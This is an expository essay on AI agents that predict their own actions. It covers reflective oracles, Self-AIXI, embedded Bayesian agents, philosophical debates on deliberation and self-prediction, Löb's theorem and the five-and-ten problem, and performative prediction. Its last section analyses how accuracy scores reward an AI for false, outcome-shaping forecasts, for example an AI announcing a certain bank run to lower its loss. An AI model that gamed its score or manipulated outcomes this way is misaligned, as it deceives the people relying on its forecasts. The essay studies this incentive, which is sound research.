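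No program can compute a reflective oracle, because computing one would make it possible to separate the programs that print 1 from those that print 0, even among programs that may never halt. No program can do this, for the same reason that none can compute the probabilities of Christiano and his co-authors. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can generate guesses that converge to each of the oracle's answer probabilities. At stage k, their method considers only the first k queries, rounds the probabilities to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ and runs each program for at most k steps. The guesses eventually reach any desired accuracy, but the program can't determine when they have done so.

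In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend this result to programs with more than two outputs. They also note that other reflective oracles are not limit-computable. An oracle can assign any probability to a program that never halts, including a number that no sequence of computed guesses approaches.

### A predictor among its own hypotheses

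A forecaster whose outputs affect the data it later sees should be able to consider the hypothesis that those data depend partly on its own outputs. Solomonoff induction, the standard idealised forecaster, cannot do this properly. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the 1960s. It predicts a sequence of bits by combining the forecasts of all programs, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The combination is harder to compute than the programs in it, so none of those programs can use the predictor's forecasts to determine its own output.

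Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that a stronger ordinary oracle makes the old predictor's forecasts computable, but no program using that oracle can compute the best predictor for all such programs. The problem recurs with each stronger oracle, much as in Tarski's hierarchy of languages. A reflective oracle ends this regress because the predictor is itself one of the programs that use the oracle.

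Let ν be any hypothesis in this class, and let K(ν) be the length in bits of its shortest description. The predictor ξ satisfies the dominance bound

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

for every finite history x. For a hypothesis with a 10-bit description, ξ therefore never gives the observed history less than 1/1,024 of the probability that the hypothesis gave it. If we score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, ξ can fall at most 10 bits behind, however long the sequence becomes.

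Kusum also proves that a hypothesis built by a computable rule from ξ's own forecasts is still in the class. This resolves the supplier question for a repeated forecast. Suppose that each day ξ outputs a probability p for A, and the assistant then recommends A with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. That rule is a computable function of the forecast, so it is one of the hypotheses that ξ dominates. The gap between ξ's forecast and the true probability must then shrink to zero with probability 1, which requires the forecasts to converge to 0.6, even if ξ is given no information about their effect on the recommendation.

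The contrary assistant's rule is not in the class, because it jumps at 1/2 and no program can compute the jump from approximate forecasts. But another of Kusum's results covers every sequence, including this assistant's outputs. It says that ξ's errors average out to zero within any range of forecasts it keeps using, provided the range has gradual edges. If ξ kept returning to forecasts some fixed margin below 1/2, its errors there would all be in the same direction and could not average out to zero. The same is true above 1/2, so the forecasts must converge to 1/2, as they do in logical induction.

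The proof uses any persistent bias to construct a competing hypothesis. If ξ's forecasts were regularly too low in some range, a short program could copy them and raise them slightly in that range. That program would be in the class and would outscore ξ by an ever-growing margin, which would contradict the dominance bound.

The same method handles incomplete models, which predict some features of a sequence and leave the rest open. For example, a rule might state that every even bit repeats the bit before it, without any prediction for the odd bits. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this rule if somebody chooses the odd bits maliciously. Kusum shows that the reflective version learns it, and more generally learns any computable rule that confines the next bit's probability to an interval. If d is the distance from ξ's forecast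 to the interval on a given day, then

2 · E[sum of d² over all days] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where E is the expected value under any process that obeys the rule, K is the length in bits of the rule's description, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. The sum is finite, so the forecasts must approach the intervals. The proof compares ξ with a copy of itself that moves each forecast to the nearest permitted value. In the supplier example, a predictor could learn that the assistant always recommends A when B is out of stock, even if B's stock levels follow no pattern that it could ever model.

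Kusum also constructs a predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to recover every hypothesis in the class. It reserves certain histories for storing the probabilities that hypotheses assign elsewhere. For instance, a forecast of 0.6 at one of these histories might encode a probability of 0.8. This alters at most one forecast along any sequence. It is an open question whether every hypothesis can already be recovered from the forecasts of the standard predictor ξ.

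### Agents that forecast their own actions

An agent has to choose actions, whereas a forecaster only gives probabilities. The best-known idealised agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It predicts its surroundings using a form of Solomonoff induction, but it doesn't predict its own future actions. It plans them by searching through every possible plan for the one with the highest expected reward.

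In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues replaced most of this planning with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a weighted mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The second mixture serves as its self-model. At each step, the agent calculates the reward it can expect from each available action if it afterwards behaves as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward and updates its self-model on that choice. Because the chosen action is at least as good as what the self-model predicted, the agent keeps making small improvements and learning to expect them.

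Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero under two main assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among its hypotheses about itself. The second is that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that even the worst single action would not, on average, leave it much further from optimal behaviour than it already is. They also tested practical approximations of both agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

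Catt and colleagues gave no example of a suitable class of policies. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct one that contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The other assumption is more doubtful. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) argues that this assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion" and gives the example of an agent that wants to reach another island and can swim well, but could also choose to sink once it is in the water.

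Suppose staying is worth 0.5, drowning 0 and reaching the island 1. If the agent's self-model gives only a 40 per cent chance that it would swim after jumping, jumping is worth 0.4, so the agent stays. If it had jumped, it would have compared swimming with drowning and chosen to swim. Its self-prediction is badly wrong, but it never jumps and so never gets the evidence that would correct it. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent is nearly optimal if it is nearly certain that it will keep choosing this way, but has since marked the proof as broken.

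AIXI would jump, because it assumes that it will carry out its plan. The same assumption fails for a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn from experience that its plans fail there.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that has no separate model of its environment. It directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action, usually takes the action with the highest predicted total, and occasionally acts at random. But those rewards depend on what the agent will do later, so it still needs hypotheses rich enough to include its own behaviour.

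Game theorists encountered this requirement as the "grain of truth" problem, which Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993. A player who learns by Bayes' rule will come to predict an opponent if the player's initial beliefs give the opponent's actual strategy some positive probability. Adding a missing strategy to one player's beliefs may change that player's best strategy, which the other player must then add to their own beliefs, and so on. Using a reflective oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players with beliefs over that class. They admit that the assumption that all the players share one oracle is hard to justify. The assumption is more natural for an agent predicting itself.

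### One's own choice as evidence

Self-AIXI learns about itself and its environment separately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an "embedded Bayesian agent" that learns about both together. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole "universe" that includes the agent, and it predicts a single sequence in which its own actions alternate with its observations. After each step, the agent gives more weight to universes that assigned a high probability to what happened, whether that was an observation or one of its own actions.

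If the agent's initial beliefs give the true universe a positive weight w, its predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history that actually unfolds, even if the universe contains other agents that are still learning. The total prediction error is at most proportional to log(1/w).

Because the agent and its surroundings belong to the same hypothesis, an action can be evidence about things it doesn't cause. The twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two copies of an agent separately choose whether to cooperate or defect, is the clearest case. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the other player cooperates with a fixed probability r, defecting is worth 1 + 4r and cooperating only 3r, so defecting is better for every r. But an agent that is certain it is playing a copy expects the copy to make the same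 choice, so it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

The agent doesn't have to be certain that the other player will make the same choice. Let c be its credence that they will, and suppose that otherwise the other player cooperates half the time. If the agent's choice doesn't change c, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| Credence c in a copy | Cooperate: 1.5 + 1.5c | Defect: 3 − 2c |
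|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

Cooperation becomes the better choice once c is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that, if you learned you had taken it, would lead you to expect the best outcome. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes, so it recommends defecting in a prisoner's dilemma even against a perfect copy. The players that Fallenstein and colleagues built use causal decision theory and therefore defect. Access to its own output probabilities doesn't by itself determine how a machine should play.

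Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential link follows from preferring simple hypotheses. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse the first agent's program. They give AI systems built on the same base model as an example.

They also prove that such agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Reaching an equilibrium that reflects the agents' actual similarities requires further conditions. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a "Reflective Universal Inductor" exists, as an alternative to reflective oracles. This predictor can reason consistently about universes whose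 agents use the same predictor.

### Where joint prediction can fail

The simplest way to build an agent like this is to apply ordinary Solomonoff induction to the combined sequence of actions and observations, without a special oracle. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this agent joint AIXI and find that it may not learn even a trivial environment, such as one where each observation repeats the agent's last action. With actions as the odd bits and observations as the even bits, this is the rule that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn.

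Joint AIXI's own actions can mislead it about the environment because they are too complex for any of its hypotheses to generate. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the whole series of correct observations falls towards zero. The usual AIXI mixture treats actions as inputs that need no explanation, and it always gives that series at least some fixed positive probability.

The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets the agent learn every deterministic environment, but they leave open whether this works for environments that involve chance. A reflective oracle avoids the difficulty, because the agent's hypotheses then include the process that produces its actions.

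Wyeth lists as an open problem how the agent would behave if it read its own source code and became almost certain of its next action. To evaluate the alternatives, it would have to work out what would follow from actions it is almost certain not to take. This calculation remains defined because the probabilities of those actions never reach exactly zero.

Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as a model of current AI systems, because a language model that acts in the world also predicts its own actions and observations as parts of one sequence. But the agents' guarantees don't carry over, because they require a prior that includes the true universe, and nothing shows that a trained network's implicit assumptions include it. A limit-computable oracle's current guess comes with no indication of how inaccurate it is, so a manager who needs a forecast today can't tell whether to rely on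 it. Wyeth, who works on these idealised agents, no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain reasoning with limited computing power. An assistant's recommendation may depend on whether it had a calculator or a page of notes, which an agent with unlimited computation wouldn't need.

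## Predicting a choice while still making it

Suppose the manager asks for p while the assistant is comparing the two quotes, rather than the day before. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a rational agent has no probability to give for a choice it is still making. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. On their view, the agent can still hold credences about what other people will do, and Levi also allowed credences about its own later choices.

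Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis, which Spohn and Levi defended, is that the agent gives its options no probabilities at all.

The strong thesis reaches well beyond the options themselves. Suppose the assistant refuses to put a number on recommending A, but tells the manager that the company has a 62 per cent chance of signing with A. Suppose it also puts that chance at 90 per cent if it recommends A and 20 per cent if it recommends B. The manager can then work out the missing number:

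P(recommends A) = (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.6.

An agent that follows the thesis must therefore not assign a probability to anything it thinks depends on its choice. It may still say how likely a contract is *given* each recommendation.

### A bet on one's own act

Spohn and Levi both start from the link between credence and betting. Someone with a credence of 0.45 in rain should think €90 a fair price for a bet that pays €200 if it rains, and should be as willing to sell the bet as to buy it. The price divided by the prize, here 0.45, is the person's betting rate. As Rabinowicz reconstructs it, Spohn's argument runs:

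1. An agent's credence in a proposition is its betting rate for that proposition.
2. A bet on one's own act changes the incentive to perform it. An agent that has bet on doing A gets the net gain, the prize minus the price, on top of whatever else A brings.
3. The agent should therefore take the bet, and then do A, whenever the net gain is large enough to make A its best option. Otherwise it should refuse.
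4. The net gain can change while the ratio of price to prize stays the same, so no ratio marks off the bets worth taking.
5. The agent therefore has no betting rate for A, and so no credence in it.

Suppose B is better than A by 4 units. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 nets 5, so the agent should buy it and switch to A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of payout to cost but nets only 2, so the agent should decline it.

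Levi treated the bet and the act as one decision. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, and the bet pays 5 if it does A. It can choose to buy the bet and do A, so it can pay any price up to 5 without losing money. Its betting rate is then 5/5, which would mean it is certain that it will do A. Levi also held that an act the agent is certain not to perform is not a real option. That removes B and leaves only the options that a theory of rational choice would approve anyway, so the theory would never rule anything out. To avoid this, Levi gave up the assumption that agents have credences about which option they will choose.

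Rabinowicz objected that an agent can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but if he isn't sure he will change lanes, he shouldn't accelerate. Similarly, an agent with any doubt about whether it will do A shouldn't pay 5 for a bet that pays 5 if it does A. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that his own scenario rules out such doubt because the agent controls the bet and the act together. If it controls only the bet, it isn't deliberating about A, and nobody denies that it can have a credence about A.

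That is a fair defence of what Levi said about bets, but it does not support the first premise, which he agreed his conclusion depends on. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek challenges that premise with an example that doesn't involve choice. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. The bet would change the credence it is supposed to measure, but he plainly had a credence before anyone offered the bet.

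Rabinowicz describes a bet that wouldn't influence the agent's choice. The agent agrees to trade a bet that it will do action A at a stated price, with no idea whether it will have to buy or sell, so the agreement gives it no new reason to do or avoid A. If it judges such agreements by their worst case, it will accept only when the price divided by the prize equals its credence that it will do A. Rabinowicz admits that this degree of ignorance is rare and that the method would hardly work in practice.

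### What such a credence would be for

Spohn argued more simply that a chooser compares what its options would lead to and takes the one it likes best, "be its probability as it may". This comparison doesn't use a probability for the option itself, so Spohn saw no reason to suppose that the chooser has one. Levi grants that an agent could assign such probabilities without contradicting itself, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon".

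Rabinowicz answers that even if an agent's credences about its own choice were useless, that wouldn't be a reason to discard them. An agent that had good evidence yesterday about what it would choose today still has that evidence when it starts to deliberate. He adds that these credences can save effort, because an agent needn't think hard about an unattractive option that it will almost certainly reject. Hájek argues that credences record uncertainty, whether or not anyone acts on them. For example, someone who plans to settle a tie between two options by tossing a fair coin should give each a probability of 1/2. In response to Levi's worry that the theory of choice would be empty, Hájek points out that an agent can be certain of choosing rationally and still need to deliberate to find out which option is rational.

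These credences matter most when an agent's choice is evidence about its situation. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, a traveller must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death, whose predictions are almost never wrong, has predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting there. Suppose surviving is worth 1,000 and the journey to Aleppo is worth −1. If q is the traveller's credence that he will stay in Damascus, it is also roughly his credence that Death is there. Staying is then worth 1,000(1 − q) and leaving is worth 1,000q − 1. The two are equal when q is 0.5005. If q is lower, staying looks better, so he becomes more inclined to stay and q rises. If q is higher, leaving looks better and q falls.

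*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes Brian Skyrms's general model of deliberation, which is built on this feedback. The agent shifts its credence towards whichever act currently looks better, treats the new credence as evidence about the world, and calculates again. James M. Joyce recommends that the traveller stop where he is indifferent, which *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives as 50.05 per cent for Damascus. The act that looks better switches at this point, just as the contrary assistant's choice switched at 1/2. The traveller can stay at the threshold because his credence describes his indecision, whereas the contrary assistant had to act on an announced number.

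Joyce nevertheless gives these credences a limited role, as Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. He thinks they help cause an action but can't justify it. As an option comes to look better, the agent grows more confident that it will decide on it. This belief tends to bring about the decision, so it is evidence for its own truth. But Joyce calls reasoning of the form "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A" always fallacious. He also holds that, while deliberating, an agent may ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do.

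### How much of the dispute is about words

That last claim is close to what Spohn and Levi wanted. Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about what to call a belief. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as partly a belief about what one will do. Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined credence through choices among gambles, kept intentions separate, so his theory does not allow for a credence in one's present choice. On both views, the chooser is making something true rather than trying to find out whether it is.

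*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) compares deliberation to other kinds of updating. Suppose a detective was 75 per cent sure at noon that the butler did it, then learned something new at lunch and is still working out what it means. We can call the 75 per cent her credence, but it is a record of what she thought before lunch. In the same way, an agent may keep its earlier forecast of its choice while it deliberates. A phone could also forecast its owner's choice throughout the deliberation, and anyone who counts owner and phone as one agent will say that this agent has a credence about the choice. Liu and Price don't count them as one agent, because the phone isn't responsible for the decision.

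Liu and Price think one substantive point still holds. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look at the weather, not into your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you will do and you are still deciding, you consider what is worth doing. Hájek finds it odd that outsiders could have a credence about your choice when you, with better evidence, could not. On Liu and Price's account, you do come to know more than the outsiders, but you do so by deciding.

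In their example, the owner of a guest house asks a guest each morning whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers by placing an order for today and making a forecast for tomorrow. If she asked whether he *expects* to order toast today, she would be repeating her first question.

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova states the thesis as the claim that, when deliberating, it isn't rational to take into account evidence about what you are likely to do. Under this version, an agent can have a credence about its own choice as long as it doesn't use that credence in deliberating. This applies directly to computer programs, which can easily use a prediction of their own choice as a premise in making that choice.

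### Löb's theorem

The clearest failures of this kind involve programs that choose by proving theorems about themselves. These failures depend on Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. A formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can express, for any of its sentences A, the sentence "A is provable in this system". Löb's theorem is that if the system proves "if A is provable in this system, then A", it also proves A.

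An article in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so "if A is provable, then A" is true for every sentence A. But the system can prove this statement only when it can also prove A itself, so it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then A".
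2. If L has a proof, the system can check that proof, so it also proves "L is provable". Putting this together with L gives A. So if L is provable, A is provable, and the system can prove this too.
3. We assumed that the system proves "if A is provable, then A". Together with step 2, this gives "if L is provable, then A".
4. That is L itself, so the system has proved L. By step 2, it proves A.

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about the sentence "This sentence is provable". That sentence resembles the truth-teller, but Löb's theorem shows that it is provable, because "If it is provable, then it holds" is trivially provable for this sentence.

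*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same difficulty in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Logics of knowledge usually have an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also form sentences like L, it can prove anything, so the paper proposes weaker logics.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. It knows its own code and knows that it gets whichever bill it takes. It searches at length for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it finds a proof where x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

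Such a proof seems impossible. But let S be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose S is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In formal logic, "if p, then q" counts as true whenever p is false, so the second half of S is vacuously true.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this from its own code.
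5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent hasn't proved anything false, so checking the proof more carefully won't help. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from a malicious source, checks it, finds it valid and makes the wrong choice.

The agent's mistake is to treat the second half of S as a reason to reject the $10. To choose well, it needs to know what it *would* get if it took the $10. The second half of S amounts to "either I don't take the $10, or I get nothing", which is true only because the agent doesn't take it. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* traces the mistake to a cruder rule, "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". Proving that you will do something is not a good reason to do it. Joyce described the same fallacy, but with a probability instead of a proof.

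Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the failure to comparing two acts, which requires the agent to rely on a conditional about the act it won't perform. Suppose the agent instead takes any act that it can prove will bring at least $7. It then relies only on a conditional whose first part it makes true, so it won't take the $5 if its proof system is sound. But somebody has to choose the standard, and a standard of $4 would let the agent take the $5. Giving the agent a default act that it abandons only for something provably better doesn't help, because the agent then has to compare acts again.

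Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. If an agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. This is a practical argument for the weak thesis. A little uncertainty makes the probability defined, but it may still not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left-hand path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Because damaged circuits would cause other trouble, it expects going right to end badly, so it keeps going left.

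Logical inductors have the same problem. A bet on what happens if the agent takes the $10 is canceled if the agent takes the $5. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a trader can therefore bet that taking the $10 will turn out badly, which can lead the agent to avoid it. The trader then loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

### Three remedies and their costs

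One remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each option at random. An agent that faces the same choice repeatedly will then see that taking the $10 pays $10, and the misleading trader will lose money. If the agent explores by taking the $5 in one round out of a hundred, it loses 5 cents a round on average. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it may treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent too sure of its next action should do something else.

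Another, less obvious problem with exploration is that it teaches the agent what happens when it acts unpredictably. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the interviewer for a security guard job can read the applicant's code. The applicant might gain from a random theft, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may excuse it as an anomaly, but an applicant with a settled policy of stealing wouldn't get the job. Similarly, if the assistant recommends supplier A once at random, the company learns little about what A would charge if A knew it was certain to be recommended.

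The agent could also choose before it consults any prediction of its present choice. It would value each bill by the rule of its world, take the better one, and only then work out what its choice implies about itself. Joyce permits an agent to ignore such evidence, and this approach would require it to. The requirement shouldn't extend to later choices, because an agent like the robot at the nuclear site has to predict those. Even for present choices, the agent loses information when its act is evidence about something else. Against an exact copy of itself, for instance, it would ignore the fact that the copy will choose as it does. The embedded Bayesian agents of the previous section would use that fact.

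Causal decision theorists usually treat the act as an intervention. The agent takes a causal model of its situation, cuts the links between the act and its usual causes, sets the act directly, and calculates what follows. If it sets the act to "take $10", the model gives $10, whatever the agent has proved about itself. But this requires a model that shows where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, and Demski and Garrabrant think finding that boundary is most of the difficulty.

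Interventions can also conflict with what the agent believes. In Death in Damascus, the traveller is sure that Death will be wherever he goes, yet he imagines changing cities while Death stays put. *Functional Decision Theory* counts this mismatch as a reason to doubt causal decision theory. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends separating the observer's viewpoint from the chooser's. An outside observer can estimate from past cases how often a predictor's forecast matches the choice, and a chooser can accept that estimate without conditioning on its own choice when evaluating its options.

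For the five-and-ten problem, intervention seems the best of the three, since the causal structure is obvious and the agent doesn't have to make mistakes to learn it. None of the three is clearly right when the situation includes a copy or a good predictor of the agent.

### Tomorrow's choice and the present one

The assistant can still answer the manager's original question, because Ramsey and Levi both allowed credences in later choices, such as tomorrow's recommendation. It can forecast that recommendation from its past recommendations, the likely quotes and its own reaction to seeing p. If seeing p would make the probability of the recommendation 0.3 + 0.5p, the assistant can answer 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

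When the assistant reads its prediction of 0.6 tomorrow and has to choose, the number isn't in itself a reason to recommend A. It may carry useful information, for example if it summarises a price comparison the assistant can no longer repeat, or if the manager has relied on it and already obtained a discount from A. Using it to break an exact tie also does no harm. But an assistant that leans towards A merely because it predicted A makes the mistake Joyce warned against. A developer who finds a slope of 0.5 in the assistant's reaction to its prediction should ask where that slope comes from.

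If the manager asks for a prediction while the assistant is still choosing, the answer "70 per cent for A" is ambiguous. It could be yesterday's forecast, a measure of how far the argument now favours A, or an estimate from a separate program that watches the assistant. The assistant should say which it means, because the manager can plan around a forecast but not around the state of an unfinished argument. If the number comes from a separate program and the assistant reads it before finishing, it becomes another announced forecast with its own reaction function.

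The assistant can also finish deciding and announce its decision. That announcement is a commitment the manager can hold it to, just as the guest house owner can charge guests for toast they ordered but not for toast they only expected to order.

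## What accuracy scores reward when the report changes the outcome

A developer who wants the assistant to forecast well will probably train it on a score that compares each forecast with the recommendation that followed. For ordinary forecasts, such as the chance of rain, suitable scores reward honest forecasts most. But when the assistant reads its forecast before it recommends a supplier, the same scores can favour a false forecast.

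### Scores that make honesty pay

Let y be 1 if the assistant recommends A and 0 if it recommends B. The squared-error loss, or Brier loss, is (p − y)², and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the assistant recommends A and 0.64 if it recommends B. If the true probability of A is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If the forecast has no influence on q, the forecaster can change only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p = q, so it can't do better than report its true belief. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Developers use its negative as the loss when they train language models to predict text.

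The term q(1 − q) is the loss that even an honest forecaster incurs because the event is uncertain. It is 0.25 when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. A forecaster that can influence q can therefore improve its score by making the event more predictable.

### A correct forecast of 0.6 and a better-scoring forecast of 1

For the assistant with the reaction f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the true probability q is f(p). The table shows the two parts of the expected loss.

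| Forecast p | Probability of A, f(p) | Loss from error | Loss from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total loss is 0.30 − 0.1p, so it falls steadily as the forecast p rises, and a report of 1 scores best. That report is false, because the assistant will still recommend B one time in five. Compared with a report of 0.6, it adds 0.04 of loss from error and removes 0.08 of loss from uncertainty.

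The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for calling something certain when it doesn't happen, so it rules out a forecast of 1. But the forecast with the best expected score is about 0.82, which is still too high, because making that forecast gives A a probability of about 0.71.

In 2020, Perdomo and three colleagues distinguished two standards for such predictions. A prediction is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score once we count its effect on the outcome. It is performatively stable if it has the best expected score when we hold fixed the outcome probabilities it produces and vary only the prediction. If ℓ(p, q) is the expected loss of reporting p when the true probability is q, an optimal p minimises ℓ(p, f(p)), and a stable prediction p* is the value of p that minimises ℓ(p, f(p*)). Oesterheld and colleagues point out that under a strictly proper rule, the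 stable predictions are exactly the fixed points. For this assistant, 0.6 is stable and 1 is optimal.

Under the Brier loss, the four reaction functions from the start compare as follows.

| Reaction function | Stable forecasts | Optimal forecast | Probability of A after the optimal forecast | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
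| p | every value | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 if p < 1/2, otherwise 0 | none | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The third assistant uses its forecast to break a tie, and the score now rewards it for committing completely to one supplier. The contrary assistant gets its best score by forecasting 0.5, although it is then certain to recommend B.

In the bank-run example, the incentive is more worrying. If the newspaper's AI announces a probability p, the probability of a run becomes f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The AI could honestly announce 0.1, for an expected loss of 0.09. But an AI that cared only about this score would announce that a run is certain, because that raises the probability of a run to 0.946 and reduces the expected loss to 0.054, the lowest available.

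### How wrong the best-scoring report can be

Calculus shows why correct forecasts so rarely score best. When p changes slightly, the expected Brier loss changes at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The first term comes from the forecast's error and the second from its influence. At a fixed point the error term is zero, so a fixed point between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if the influence term is zero too. That requires either p = 1/2, as for the assistant with the reaction 1 − p, or a slope of exactly zero at that point. For the first assistant at 0.6, the influence term is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1, so raising the forecast lowers the loss.

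Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such exceptions have probability zero under fairly mild conditions. They assume f is a smooth function drawn at random from a distribution spread out enough that no particular combination of value and slope has positive probability at any point. For any twice-differentiable strictly proper rule, there is then zero probability that any fixed point is optimal. The theorem excludes fixed points that give some outcome a probability of 0. With two outcomes, those are forecasts of 0 or 1, which get a perfect score when correct.

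They also limit how inaccurate an optimal report can be. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster whose belief is p. With two outcomes, every optimal report satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

The factor |f′(p)| measures how strongly the outcome responds to a small change in the report. The slope |G′(p)| measures how much the forecaster gains when the event becomes more predictable, and the curvature G″(p) measures how quickly the score falls as the report departs from the truth. For the Brier loss, the ratio |G′(p)|/G″(p) equals |p − 1/2|, so our assistant's error at p = 1 can be at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual error is 0.2.

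If the slope never exceeds some L below 1, dividing the bound by 1 − L gives a limit on how far the report can be from the fixed point. That limit is 0.5 here, and the actual distance is 0.4. The report is much more accurate when its influence is weaker. An assistant with the same fixed point but a slope of 0.2 would report about 0.63, and the true probability would be about 0.61.

A different scoring rule can shrink the error when there are only two outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in one model of this kind. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for any known limit on the slope, some proper rule keeps the error as small as we like. They use exponential rules, for which |G′|/G″ is the same small number at every p. With G(p) = e^(50p), our assistant would report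 0.62, and the true probability would be 0.61.

However, the stakes under this rule vary enormously. A small misreport near 2/3 is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as an equal one near 1/2, so a model trained on the rule might hardly learn to forecast in the middle of the range. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. The rule also still rewards some fixed points more than others. In the bank-run example, e^(50p) would lead the AI to report close to 0.9, making a run likely, even though a report of 0.1 would be just as honest.

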